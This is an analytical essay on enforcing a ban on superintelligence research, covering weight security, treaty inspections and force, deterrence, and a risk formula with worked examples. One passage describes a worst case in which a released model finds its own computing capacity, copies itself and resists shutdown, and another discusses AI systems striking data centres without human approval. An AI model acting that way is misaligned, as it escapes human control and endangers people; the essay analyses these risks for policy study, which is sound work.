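A stolen model could undo much of this, because it would let a project skip the most expensive part of its work. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to resist the most capable states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Belfield expected companies to need help from their governments' security agencies to reach the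 upper levels.

Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that a developer could extract its own weights from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Surveillance that begins after training may therefore be too late, and good security lengthens *T* only if it is in place before the model exists.

Unpublished methods are even harder to contain because people can remember them. American law already lets the government bar an inventor from disclosing a patent application, and it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson proposes that legal developers could favour methods that work only at large scale, and design chips and software together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. A thief with few chips would then gain little from stealing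 the methods. Under a ban, these measures would matter mostly for methods that already exist.

It is unclear whether governments could ever be confident that nobody had stolen a model. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research on the group's scenario, lists this as an open question. In the scenario, the United States and China resume development only after they trust each other's precautions.

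### Who judges the evidence

Once someone reports a suspected violation, *s* depends first on who has to be convinced. Under the draft, a member that suspects another must notify it, and the accused has five days to explain, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not resolve the suspicion, the Executive Council can order an inspection with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors could therefore enter a site about six days after the complaint if the council agreed at once.

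It might not agree at all, since the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that the *AI 2040* scenario explains in detail how governments would see each other's chips but includes no procedure for making decisions. The team behind the scenario has replied that they debated how much structure to impose and chose to leave governments room to handle cases as they arose. That flexibility is useful for writing rules, but much less useful when one side has found an alarming facility and the other says it is a weather-forecasting centre.

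Most findings would be ambiguous. Suppose that 2 per cent of suspicious sites contain banned work, and that an unexplained electrical load is 20 times as likely at those sites as at innocent ones. Finding such a load would raise the odds that a site contains banned work from 1:49 to 20:49, or a probability of 29 per cent. That is easily high enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify bombing the site. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 89 per cent. An agreement should therefore set a low standard of proof for inspections and a much higher one for force. The draft mentions "credible information" for inspections and "credible evidence" for force, but it doesn't specify how strong either must be.

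The draft requires the owner of declared chips to switch them off if the Technical Body can't establish that the chips are being used within the rules. It sets no such default for undeclared sites, where a covert project is most likely to be.

### From inspection to force

The table shows the steps available under the draft, from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Ask the accused for an explanation | Any member |
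| Inspect the site | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Impose extra monitoring or require the surrender of chips | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas | Individual members, or the council by calling for sanctions |
| Ask the UN Security Council to act | Any member |
| Sabotage by computer, seize chips, or disable a facility by military force | Any member with credible evidence |

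The option in the last row avoids the veto because a state could act alone and the council would review its decision afterwards. Except in an emergency, the state would have to try milder steps first. It would also have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The draft forbids it to annex territory or change the regime, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

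Article XII spells out these rules because Scher and colleagues think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Their other precedents are less encouraging; North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

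A state that wanted to leave the AI agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members could still use force against it after it left. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips before leaving, so this rule mainly gives the other members a clear early sign of its intentions.

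### Why a late response lowers *s*

A verifier can find a project and still fail to stop it. Let *w* be the chance that governments agree to act and the action works, and let *d* be the time in years between discovery and shutdown. If discovery is equally likely at any point in a project that takes *T* years, the chance that enough time remains is 1 − *d*/*T*. The stopping probability is then *s* = *w* × (1 − *d*/*T*). Every row of the table uses the same two values of *T*, 8 and 4 years, so that only the response changes. These are the central values given earlier for a covert state project.

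| Response | *w* | *d* (years) | *s* if *T* = 8 | *s* if *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police act quickly against a private group | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| A united council confronts a smaller state | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A divided council confronts a great power | 0.5 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The inputs are judgements, though the three-year figure has a precedent. About three years passed between Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 and Yeltsin's admission of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Quicker decisions become more valuable as *T* falls, because a delay that still leaves time to stop a slow project could let a fast one finish.

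### A great power and a private group

Police could arrest a private group's members, seize its chips and cut off its electricity, usually without consulting another government. An assessor could use an *s* of 0.8 to 0.95 for a group or company in a state that enforces the ban. But copies of the group's models and methods might survive the raid, and members who escaped could restart the work elsewhere. If the state protected the violator, the case would become a dispute between governments.

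A smaller state might resist sanctions, but it could rarely defend a large data centre against the United States and China together. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable, with the low end applying to a state that has nuclear weapons or a protector on the council.

For the United States or China, the range might be 0.1 to 0.5. Each has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, in addition to its veto. The promise not to retaliate provides little assurance, because a state that has already broken the ban could easily break that promise too.

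Some strategists think the great powers would stop each other anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid it made to dominate through AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They also want stabilising measures to accompany the threat of sabotage.

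Davidson doubts that the threat would be credible in *AI 2040*, where the United States and China keep their data centres within each other's reach. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking, and in the scenario it could also stop China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. That loss would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the violation might still be in dispute. Davidson adds that leaders change and that companies would lobby against destroying so much valuable property.

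Barnett is more hopeful, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industries would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others. That is plausible in the first years of a ban, but less convincing twenty years later, when the leaders who negotiated the agreement have retired and nothing terrible has happened.

### What existing institutions can do

No institution that exists in December 2026 was designed to enforce a ban. The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a model off the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per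 cent of worldwide turnover. But these powers apply to models offered in Europe, and a covert project would not offer its model to anyone. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary and carries no legal penalties of its own. The US–China dialogue has not yet produced any limits or inspections.

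These institutions could help with established developers by improving security and giving employees a safe way to report problems. None can forbid a training run because it might lead to superintelligence, register chips across borders or pay researchers to do other work. None can send foreign inspectors into a suspected military site, decide that a government has cheated or shut down its facility. The UN Security Council could in theory order sanctions or force, but the United States and China both have vetoes there too. That leaves export controls, intelligence agencies and armed forces, which each government uses as it sees fit.

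Belfield proposed filling part of the gap with an international AI agency that would check each country's regulation, and a treaty that would let only compliant countries import advanced chips. Countries would then have a reason to accept inspections before anyone agreed to a ban. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build. His proposal assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous numbers of chips, and he says it would be much less compelling if better methods reduced that need.

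### Could stored-up chips make a collapse worse?

Davidson's main criticism of *AI 2040* is that its safeguards would accumulate what he calls "dry tinder". In the scenario, governments agree to pause improvements in software around 2030 but let the number of chips grow. Computing capacity rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that ten times as much capacity would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster, and a year's progress might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a year's progress might take about a day. Researchers would also have published methods that nobody was allowed to use, and a violator could adopt them all at once.

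The larger figure is doubtful, because some experiments take time however many chips a project has. It is also very sensitive to the assumed effect of computing capacity on speed. The AI Futures Project estimates in its later post that a tenth of the computing capacity would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. Applied to the ten-thousandfold increase, that range implies a speed-up of 150 to 4,100 times.

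Davidson would instead start by halting hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved to be a mistake, whereas destroying valuable chips and factories would be politically very difficult. The disadvantage is that better software can leak to covert projects. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan based on limiting chips might be easier to enforce, and has asked for more research on it.

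A ban on research avoids much of the problem with unused methods, but it doesn't by itself prevent chips from accumulating. A run of 10^28 FLOP that would occupy 500,000 H100s for 19 months would take a hundred times as many chips less than six days. The draft's optional cap on annual chip production is therefore more important than it looks. Its drawback is that legal users of AI would have to share a nearly fixed supply of chips.

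### Would enforcement concentrate power or cause a war?

Critics of these plans also fear that control over computing would become control over people. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central registers of chips and researchers, but they argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, similarly replies to critics of *AI 2040* that serious problems often require real restrictions, which aren't the same as authoritarianism.

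The comparison with a superintelligence in private hands works only for readers who think one is likely soon. It also doesn't answer the more specific complaint that, under the draft, two governments would decide which other countries could have advanced chips. Giving more countries seats would spread that power, but a larger council would take longer to reach consensus, which would lower *s*. Majority voting, as in the annotated treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, could give other states real influence without giving each a veto.

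The danger of war is harder to dismiss, because a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another's data centre. If the chance of such an attack were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 26 per cent. To limit this danger, Scher and colleagues rely on explicit rules, proportionate force and a duty to stop once the threat is over. These would reduce misunderstandings, but the target might still see an air strike as disproportionate.

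Davidson suggests that hesitation could be avoided by having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would raise *s* if a delay of days might be fatal, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake. Under a ban with few chips, projects would probably take years, so there is little reason to accept that danger.

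### Can a ban last without an end date?

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions when alignment researchers had a multi-year record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Nobody knows how long that would take. Meanwhile, inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters as training methods improved, and the public would grow more impatient for the benefits of better AI.

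*AI 2040* rejects an indefinite halt partly for this reason. According to thezvi, it describes a halt as unstable and hard to win support for, and prefers continuing to develop AI slowly and sharing the gains. Nate Soares, who favours a complete shutdown, replies that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He thinks the slower plan might still help if its failures persuaded leaders to stop.

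Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a longer one because five years might not be enough. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft provides for a review conference every three years, which would be a sensible time to compare the two. How long the ban stayed enforceable would depend mostly on how much it had slowed research.

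### How governments could lose these options

All these measures assume that governments can still impose a ban when they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| What fails | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers learn to defeat chip monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely; untracked chip production | – |
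| Limits on training | – | Training across scattered sites; research restrictions fail | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less computation |
| Prevention of dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate without people |
| Political support | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; leaders won't enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | – |

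The political failures are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A new government can accept inspections that the last one refused, but it can't make people forget a training method. The failures also reinforce one another. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen failures as possible direct causes of someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, including untracked chips, distributed training and a refusal to allow inspections.

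The worst case is the release of a model that can find its own computing capacity, copy itself and resist shutdown. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet as responses. Even those might fail, because some data centres have shielding. In this case, *s* would be close to zero whatever the agreement said.

Barnett's classification is based on reasoned judgement and gives no probabilities or dates. He emphasises that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early, even if they haven't decided whether they want a ban.

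Barnett first recommends that governments find existing stockpiles of chips and require next-generation chips to report their location in order to work. They should also encourage small buyers to rent computing capacity instead of owning it, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Developers should have to report dangerous capabilities, incidents and their stocks of hardware. Barnett considers the burden relatively small. This is fair for governments and large companies, but less so for a university that would lose the right to buy its own cluster.

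Diplomacy would be harder, since neither the United States nor China would now accept inspectors at sensitive military sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. He suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. This would reveal little, because intelligence agencies probably know the largest sites already, and it would let each government test the other's honesty before either had to depend on it.

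## Combining the estimates into a probability

An assessor who has chosen a value for each input can combine the values into the probability that a rogue project causes a catastrophe within a given number of years. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate the probability.

### The formula step by step

If verifiers find a project at a rate of *f* a year, and the authorities stop a project they know about with probability *s*, then the authorities stop a given project at a rate of *f* × *s* a year. The chance that a project lasts the *T* years it needs is e^(−*f* × *s* × *T*).

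Projects with the means to finish start at a rate of *a* per year, and a finished project leads to catastrophe with probability *q*. Catastrophes therefore occur at a rate of *h* = *a* × e^(−*f* × *s* × *T*) × *q* per year.

This rate applies only to the first *Y* − *T* years of a ban that lasts *Y* years, because a project that starts later can't finish before the ban ends. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*h* × (*Y* − *T*)).

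The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. One group a year resumes banned research, and a fifth of these groups could finish, so *a* is 0.2. The value of *f* is 0.4, with 0.1 from chip records and satellite images and 0.3 from informants and other human sources. The other values are 0.75 for *s*, 8 years for *T*, 0.15 for *q* and 20 years for *Y*.

With these values, *f* × *s* is 0.3. A project has a 74 per cent chance of getting through any one year and a 9 per cent chance of getting through eight. The rate *h* is 0.2 × 0.09 × 0.15, or about 0.0027 a year, which is about one catastrophe every 370 years. Only projects that start in the first 12 years of the ban can finish before it ends, so the 20-year risk is 1 − e^(−0.0027 × 12), or 3.2 per cent.

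That figure comes from an invented example and is not an estimate of the real risk. Its *f* of 0.3 from human sources is above the earlier range of 0.03 to 0.2 for a covert state project, and its *s* of 0.75 is far too high for the United States or China. For a covert project in either country, values nearer the middle of the earlier ranges would be 0.05 for *a*, 0.3 for *f*, 0.3 for *s*, 8 years for *T* and 0.3 for *q*. These give 8.4 per cent over 20 years, even though attempts are only a quarter as frequent as in the invented example.

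The formula also leaves out projects that already exist when the ban begins. If there were a 20 per cent chance that a great power secretly continued such a project and needed four more years, the total would rise from 8.4 to about 12 per cent.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Risk in the invented example | Risk from a great power |
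|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Halve *a* | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Halve *q* | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Double *f* | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Halve *f* | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| Raise *s* by a third | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| Halve *T* | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Double *T* | 0.1% | 1.4% |

In the invented example, halving the number of attempts halves the risk, but doubling the finding rate cuts it by a factor of eleven. This is because *a* multiplies the result once, whereas *f*, *s* and *T* are in the exponent, so their effect compounds with each year the project runs. Doubling *f* cuts a project's chance of surviving eight years from 9 per cent to 0.8 per cent. *T* has the strongest effect because a shorter project spends fewer years at risk of discovery and leaves more of the ban's 20 years for another project to start and finish.

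This ranking holds only when verifiers are already fairly good. Doubling *f* multiplies *h* by e^(−*f* × *s* × *T*), so it does more than halving *a* only if *f* × *s* × *T* is above 0.69. The product is 2.4 in the invented example and 0.72 for the great power, where the two changes are almost equally valuable. For a project with 50 staff and a finding rate of 0.01 a year, the product would be below 0.1, and deterring attempts would do far more good than doubling such a low rate.

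*T* and *s* are also linked, because a fast project leaves governments less time to respond. If shutting down a discovered project takes a year, halving *T* from 8 to 4 years lowers *s* from 0.75 to about 0.64. The risk in the invented example then rises to 15.8 per cent instead of 13.5.

### When governments get only one chance

The formula assumes that if the authorities fail to stop a project after verifiers find it, verifiers can find it again and the authorities can try again with the same odds. This assumption is reasonable when the first report was too weak to act on and better evidence may follow, but it is too optimistic when governments held back for political reasons, because those reasons will probably still apply the next time.

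If the first discovery is the only chance to stop a project, the project survives with probability 1 − *s* × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*)). In the invented example, this probability is 28 per cent instead of 9, and the 20-year risk is 9.6 per cent instead of 3.2. The great-power figure rises from 8.4 to 12.3 per cent.

The most useful measures change too. Doubling *f* now lowers the risk in the invented example only from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent, because verifiers would have found nearly every project anyway. Raising *s* from 0.75 to 0.9 halves the risk. This version is closer to the definition of *s* as the chance that someone halts a discovered project in time, so 3.2 per cent is best read as the optimistic end of a range. An assessor should calculate both versions. A large gap between them means the response to a discovery needs more attention than detection.

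### Why an average input gives the wrong answer

Nobody knows *T*, so the expected risk is the average of the risks at each plausible value of *T*, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose *T* is equally likely to be 4 or 12 years. The risk is 13.5 per cent if *T* is 4 and 0.7 per cent if *T* is 12, so the expected risk is 7.1 per cent. This is more than double the 3.2 per cent that comes from using the average value of *T*, which is still 8.

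This happens because a *T* below the average adds much more risk than a *T* the same distance above it removes. About 95 per cent of the 7.1 per cent comes from the possibility that *T* is 4, which an assessor who uses only the average leaves out. Uncertainty about the finding rate has the same effect. If *f* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, its mean is still 0.4, but the expected risk is 9.2 per cent.

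The remedy is to give each input a range and have a computer draw thousands of combinations, calculate the risk for each, and average the results. Inputs that move together should be drawn together. For example, if more efficient training methods shorten *T*, they also make smaller sites sufficient, which lowers *f*.

The ranges suggested earlier for a great power are very wide. With *T* fixed at 8 years, the probability over 20 years is 0.04 per cent if every input is at the most reassuring end of its range, and 86 per cent if every input is at the most alarming end. The inputs are very unlikely to all lie at the same end, so the average over many draws is more useful than either extreme, though taking more draws does not make up for poor ranges.

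### What years of silence would show

Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a covert project at 10 per cent when a ban begins, and five years pass without news of one. If a project would come to light at a rate of 0.3 a year, the value of *f* × *s* in the invented example, it would have a 22 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. If there were no project, there would certainly be no news of one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers the assessor's estimate to (0.1 × 0.22) / (0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9), or 2.4 per cent.

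Using *f* × *s* as the rate assumes that the public learns of a project only when the authorities stop it. If verifiers also announced the projects that were not stopped, the rate would be the full 0.4 a year and the belief would fall further, to 1.5 per cent. If governments kept discoveries secret, as Britain and the United States at first did with the Soviet biological programme, outsiders could infer much less from public silence.

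Silence is also weak evidence about projects that are hard to find. For a project with a finding rate of 0.01 a year, five years without a detection lower the probability only from 10 to 9.6 per cent. An assessor should therefore keep separate probabilities for large and small projects. After a decade of silence, an assessor might reasonably dismiss the possibility of a covert data centre with 100,000 chips but have learned almost nothing about whether a 50-person team exists.

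An assessor should also doubt the inputs if verifiers find no projects for many years. With the invented values, verifiers would expect to find about 3.4 projects in 20 years and would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding none. If they found none, attempts might be ten times rarer than assumed, which would make the 20-year risk 0.3 per cent. Or verifiers might be ten times worse at finding projects than assumed, which would make the risk 25 per cent. Finding none would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 71 per cent in the first and 41 per cent in the second.

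Waiting longer would distinguish between these explanations only slowly, and testing detection directly would be quicker. For example, a cooperating government could set up a harmless hidden site and see whether inspectors found it. Without such tests, politicians would probably take a lack of detected violations as proof that the ban was working.

### A published model of covert nuclear programmes

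The most similar published calculation is about nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model how AI could change the chance that a state tries to build a bomb undetected. They score such states' ability to hide as P and others' ability to detect them as D. P starts at 20 and D at 50 because detection has the advantage today.

P follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, since commercial AI improves continuously and physical limits eventually slow it down. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The chance of detecting an attempt is 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D))). The chance is almost 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the scores are equal and never less than 10 per cent.

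The attempt rate, which statisticians call a hazard function because it can change over time, is

λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (P − D − 40)))].

The rate of attempts starts at about 0.05 a year and approaches 0.20 if hiding becomes much easier than detection, because states that had been deterred would then be tempted to try. Allison and Herzog multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one such attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

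The paper gives three reasons for its starting rate of 0.05 a year. First, according to the paper, this rate reproduces the IAEA's assessments, which put the chance of detection at about 90 per cent. Second, about ten advanced states could build nuclear weapons but haven't, and a 0.5 per cent chance a year for each adds up to 0.05. Third, inspectors and intelligence agencies have uncovered two secret programmes that began after 1991, in Iran and Syria, which is a rate of 0.06 a year over 34 years.

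The table gives R(10) with the corresponding probability in brackets. Hiding ability doubles about every three years in the "limited" scenario, every 25 months in the "disruptive" one and every seven months in the "transformative" one. Better detection means three large upgrades within six years instead of two modest upgrades. Opportunism means the attempt rate rises as hiding gets easier; without it, the rate stays at 0.05.

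| AI progress | Neither | Better detection | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow. When progress is fastest, it barely helps unless states are opportunistic, and even then the chance of an undetected attempt is still 59 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing such progress would gain more from restricting the enabling technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

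Allison and Herzog describe the index behind the 76 per cent figure as a heuristic, so the figure should be read as an illustration rather than a forecast. They chose several scenarios because they had too little confidence in the inputs to produce a single estimate. The scores of 20 and 50 aren't measurements, and their claim that opportunism can cause a fourfold rise in attempts rests, in their words, on "plausibility rather than precedent". They also acknowledge that real decisions to seek a bomb aren't independent of one another.

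Their discussion of sensitivity is inconsistent. In the main text they write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in the appendix they find that cutting it from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by only about a quarter. The formula is consistent with the appendix, because when hiding is far ahead of detection, raising the minimum from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the share of attempts that go undetected only from 90 to 85 per cent.

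The nuclear results can't be compared directly with the 3.2 per cent for a ban on AI research, because the nuclear model has no completion time or stopping probability, so an undetected attempt counts even if it would have failed. But the nuclear model does account for opportunism, whereas the simpler formula assumes that *a* stays the same however good detection is. If *f* in the invented example fell by half and *a* doubled because potential violators noticed, the 20-year risk would be 19.5 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent if only *f* fell. Detection is also more valuable than the sensitivity table suggests, because a verifier with a good reputation deters attempts.

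### Detection methods that fail together

Adding 0.1 for physical searches to 0.3 for human sources assumes that the two work independently. But a government that can keep inspectors away from its electricity records can usually intimidate its staff too, so the same state may defeat both. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that neither method works against a particular violator. If neither works, nobody stops the project, and the 20-year risk is 30 per cent. Averaging this with the other 90 per cent of cases gives an overall risk of 5.9 per cent, nearly double the original figure.

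A violator can also choose which rule to evade, as Baker and colleagues point out. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that a declared model was produced as claimed, checking that it has the required properties, accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden ones. A violator who wants to avoid being caught will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the whole system's chance of catching them is that of its weakest check.

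If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of the misuse of declared chips but only 40 per cent of hidden sites, a sensible violator builds a hidden site, so the relevant figure is 40 per cent. Raising the 95 to 99 wouldn't improve the chance of catching that violator. Using several methods helps when they can detect the same kind of violation. Informants and satellites can both expose a hidden site, so their detection rates combine, but a camera in a declared data centre doesn't make hidden sites any easier to find. Baker and colleagues note one exception, in which a violator cheats a little on several tasks, for example by combining some diverted chips from known data centres with a small hidden cluster.

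An assessor should therefore use the *f* of the project a well-informed violator would choose, which may be much lower than the *f* of a typical project. In the invented example, a 50-person project that relied on AI systems might face a rate of 0.01 from human sources instead of 0.3. With the other inputs unchanged, the 20-year risk would be 17 per cent, though running AI researchers on scarce chips might lengthen *T*.

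Violators and their rivals also react to one another, which the formula leaves out because it describes a straight chain of events. Chin distinguishes risks that develop along such a chain from those with feedback loops, in which small failures can set off larger ones. For example, the discovery of a covert project in one country could persuade another to start its own, even if the first was stopped. If each attempt provoked half an attempt elsewhere on average, and those provoked others at the same rate, the total number of attempts would double and the risk in the invented example would rise to 6.3 per cent.

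### Changing rates and the end of the ban

The formula uses fixed inputs, but several would change over 20 years. Better methods shorten *T*, and more efficient chips lower *f*. If *T* fell to 4 years and *f* to 0.2, the yearly rate *h* in the invented example would rise from 0.27 to 1.6 per cent. A ban could then look safe on average while most of its risk lay in its final years. An assessor can easily adapt the formula by calculating each year separately, but then needs a forecast of how quickly the inputs will change.

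Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that these trends will make such agreements impossible to verify within a few decades, and that stopping the trends entirely could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. A ban on research would slow the trends, but that would only postpone the problem.

Alexander considers the collapse of the agreement a bigger danger than a covert project. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years. Alexander chose these examples to support the argument, and other treaties have lasted much longer. But the examples show that governments sometimes abandon verification for reasons unrelated to cheating.

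An assessor can add the ban's collapse as a separate route to catastrophe. If a ban had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 46 per cent chance of collapsing within 20 years. If the race that followed had a 10 per cent chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, this route would carry a risk of about 4.6 per cent, more than the 3.2 per cent from covert projects in the invented example. Measures that make the ban tolerable, such as letting people keep using existing AI, might therefore reduce the total risk more than another round of inspections would.

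### Asking experts or writing scenarios

Instead of using a formula, an assessor could ask specialists for the probability, a method called expert elicitation. Careful assessors question the experts separately, test them on related questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who do well. Experts can take account of politics, personalities and classified information that no formula includes. But nobody has experience of a ban on AI research, so there are few suitable test questions. Specialists who read the same papers may also all make the same mistake.

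Experts are more useful for estimating the inputs. An intelligence officer may have a well-founded view of *f* but not of *q*, and an alignment researcher may have the reverse. Separate estimates also make disagreements easier to locate. But the assessor should calculate a risk from each expert's answers and then average the risks. If one expert puts *T* at 4 years and another at 12, averaging their answers first would produce the misleading 3.2 per cent again.

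Breaking a question into parts can make the final estimate too low, because people who multiply several probabilities tend to estimate each one without taking into account that the earlier steps have already happened. A simple check is to ask the same experts for the overall probability as well. If they say 10 per cent and their inputs imply 1 per cent, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

Scenario exercises such as *AI 2040* instead follow a single course of events in detail. Writing one forces people to say who acts, when, and how others respond, which often reveals connections that a formula leaves out. The covert-project estimates in *AI 2040* came from this process. But Alexander calls the scenario a wish list, not a prediction. By design, the United States makes only good decisions in it, although other countries behave realistically and try to cheat. Its estimate that inspectors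 could locate 98.5 per cent of chips therefore depends on unusually competent government, and an assessor of a real ban should expect a lower figure.

A detailed scenario also seems more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more convincing but less probable. Writing several scenarios with different endings would help, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

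Chin's pathway modelling falls between a narrative and a mathematical model. The analyst draws a flowchart from an initial hazard, such as a capable model, through an event to the resulting harm, and marks the points where someone could intervene, without having to assign probabilities. Chin notes that financial firms usually use "risk modelling" to mean a mathematical model, while people who work on AI risk put less emphasis on numbers. A flowchart is a good way to notice a missing safeguard, but it can't show whether a new whistleblower programme would reduce the risk more than a new satellite would.

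The formula works best for comparing two policies. Each total depends heavily on guesses, but many of the guesses are the same for both policies, so the ranking can be more reliable than either total. An assessor with limited time would do well to use scenarios to look for missing routes, experts to set the ranges, and the formula to check that the experts' answers are consistent.

### Comparing the figure with the risk without a ban

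A 3.2 per cent chance of catastrophe is far higher than anyone would accept from a power station. But that figure alone can't show whether a ban is worthwhile, because having no ban is also dangerous. Without one, developers could work openly, with far more chips than a rogue actor would have, and could build superintelligence sooner.

The comparison depends on what happens when the ban ends. Many supporters of a slowdown expect superintelligence to arrive eventually. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* argues that people can't prevent it but can delay it until the world is ready. Suppose that legal developers would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when they built superintelligence. If a 20-year ban carried a 3.2 per cent risk of its own and only postponed that 10 per cent risk, the total would be 12.9 per cent, and the ban would have made a catastrophe more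 likely.

If alignment research during those 20 years cut the later risk to 5 per cent, the total would be 8 per cent. The ban breaks even if the later risk falls to about 7 per cent. The case for a temporary ban therefore depends as much on progress in alignment research during the ban as on enforcement. A permanent ban would avoid the later risk, but the danger from rogue projects would last as long as the ban.

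Estimates of the risk with and without a ban have to assume the same view of misalignment. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can't compare a 90 per cent risk without a ban to a 3.2 per cent risk under one, because the 3.2 per cent assumes a *q* of 0.15. With a *q* of 0.9, the 20-year risk under the ban is 17.8 per cent. That is still much lower than 90 per cent, so the ban looks very attractive to them, though far from safe. Someone who puts *q* at 0.03 gets a risk of 0.7 per cent under the ban, and may decide that the difference is too small to justify a ban.

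A fair comparison also includes a ban's other effects. Enforcement could lead to war, and people would wait longer for whatever advanced AI might cure or prevent. Alexander points out that the danger from AI should fall as alignment research continues, while the accumulated danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats grows with each year of delay. At some point, another year of waiting does more harm than good. He guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries, but offers no calculation. If those other threats carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year that safe superintelligence would remove, 20 years of delay would add about 2 percentage points of risk, which would cancel almost all of the ban's advantage in the 8 per cent case.
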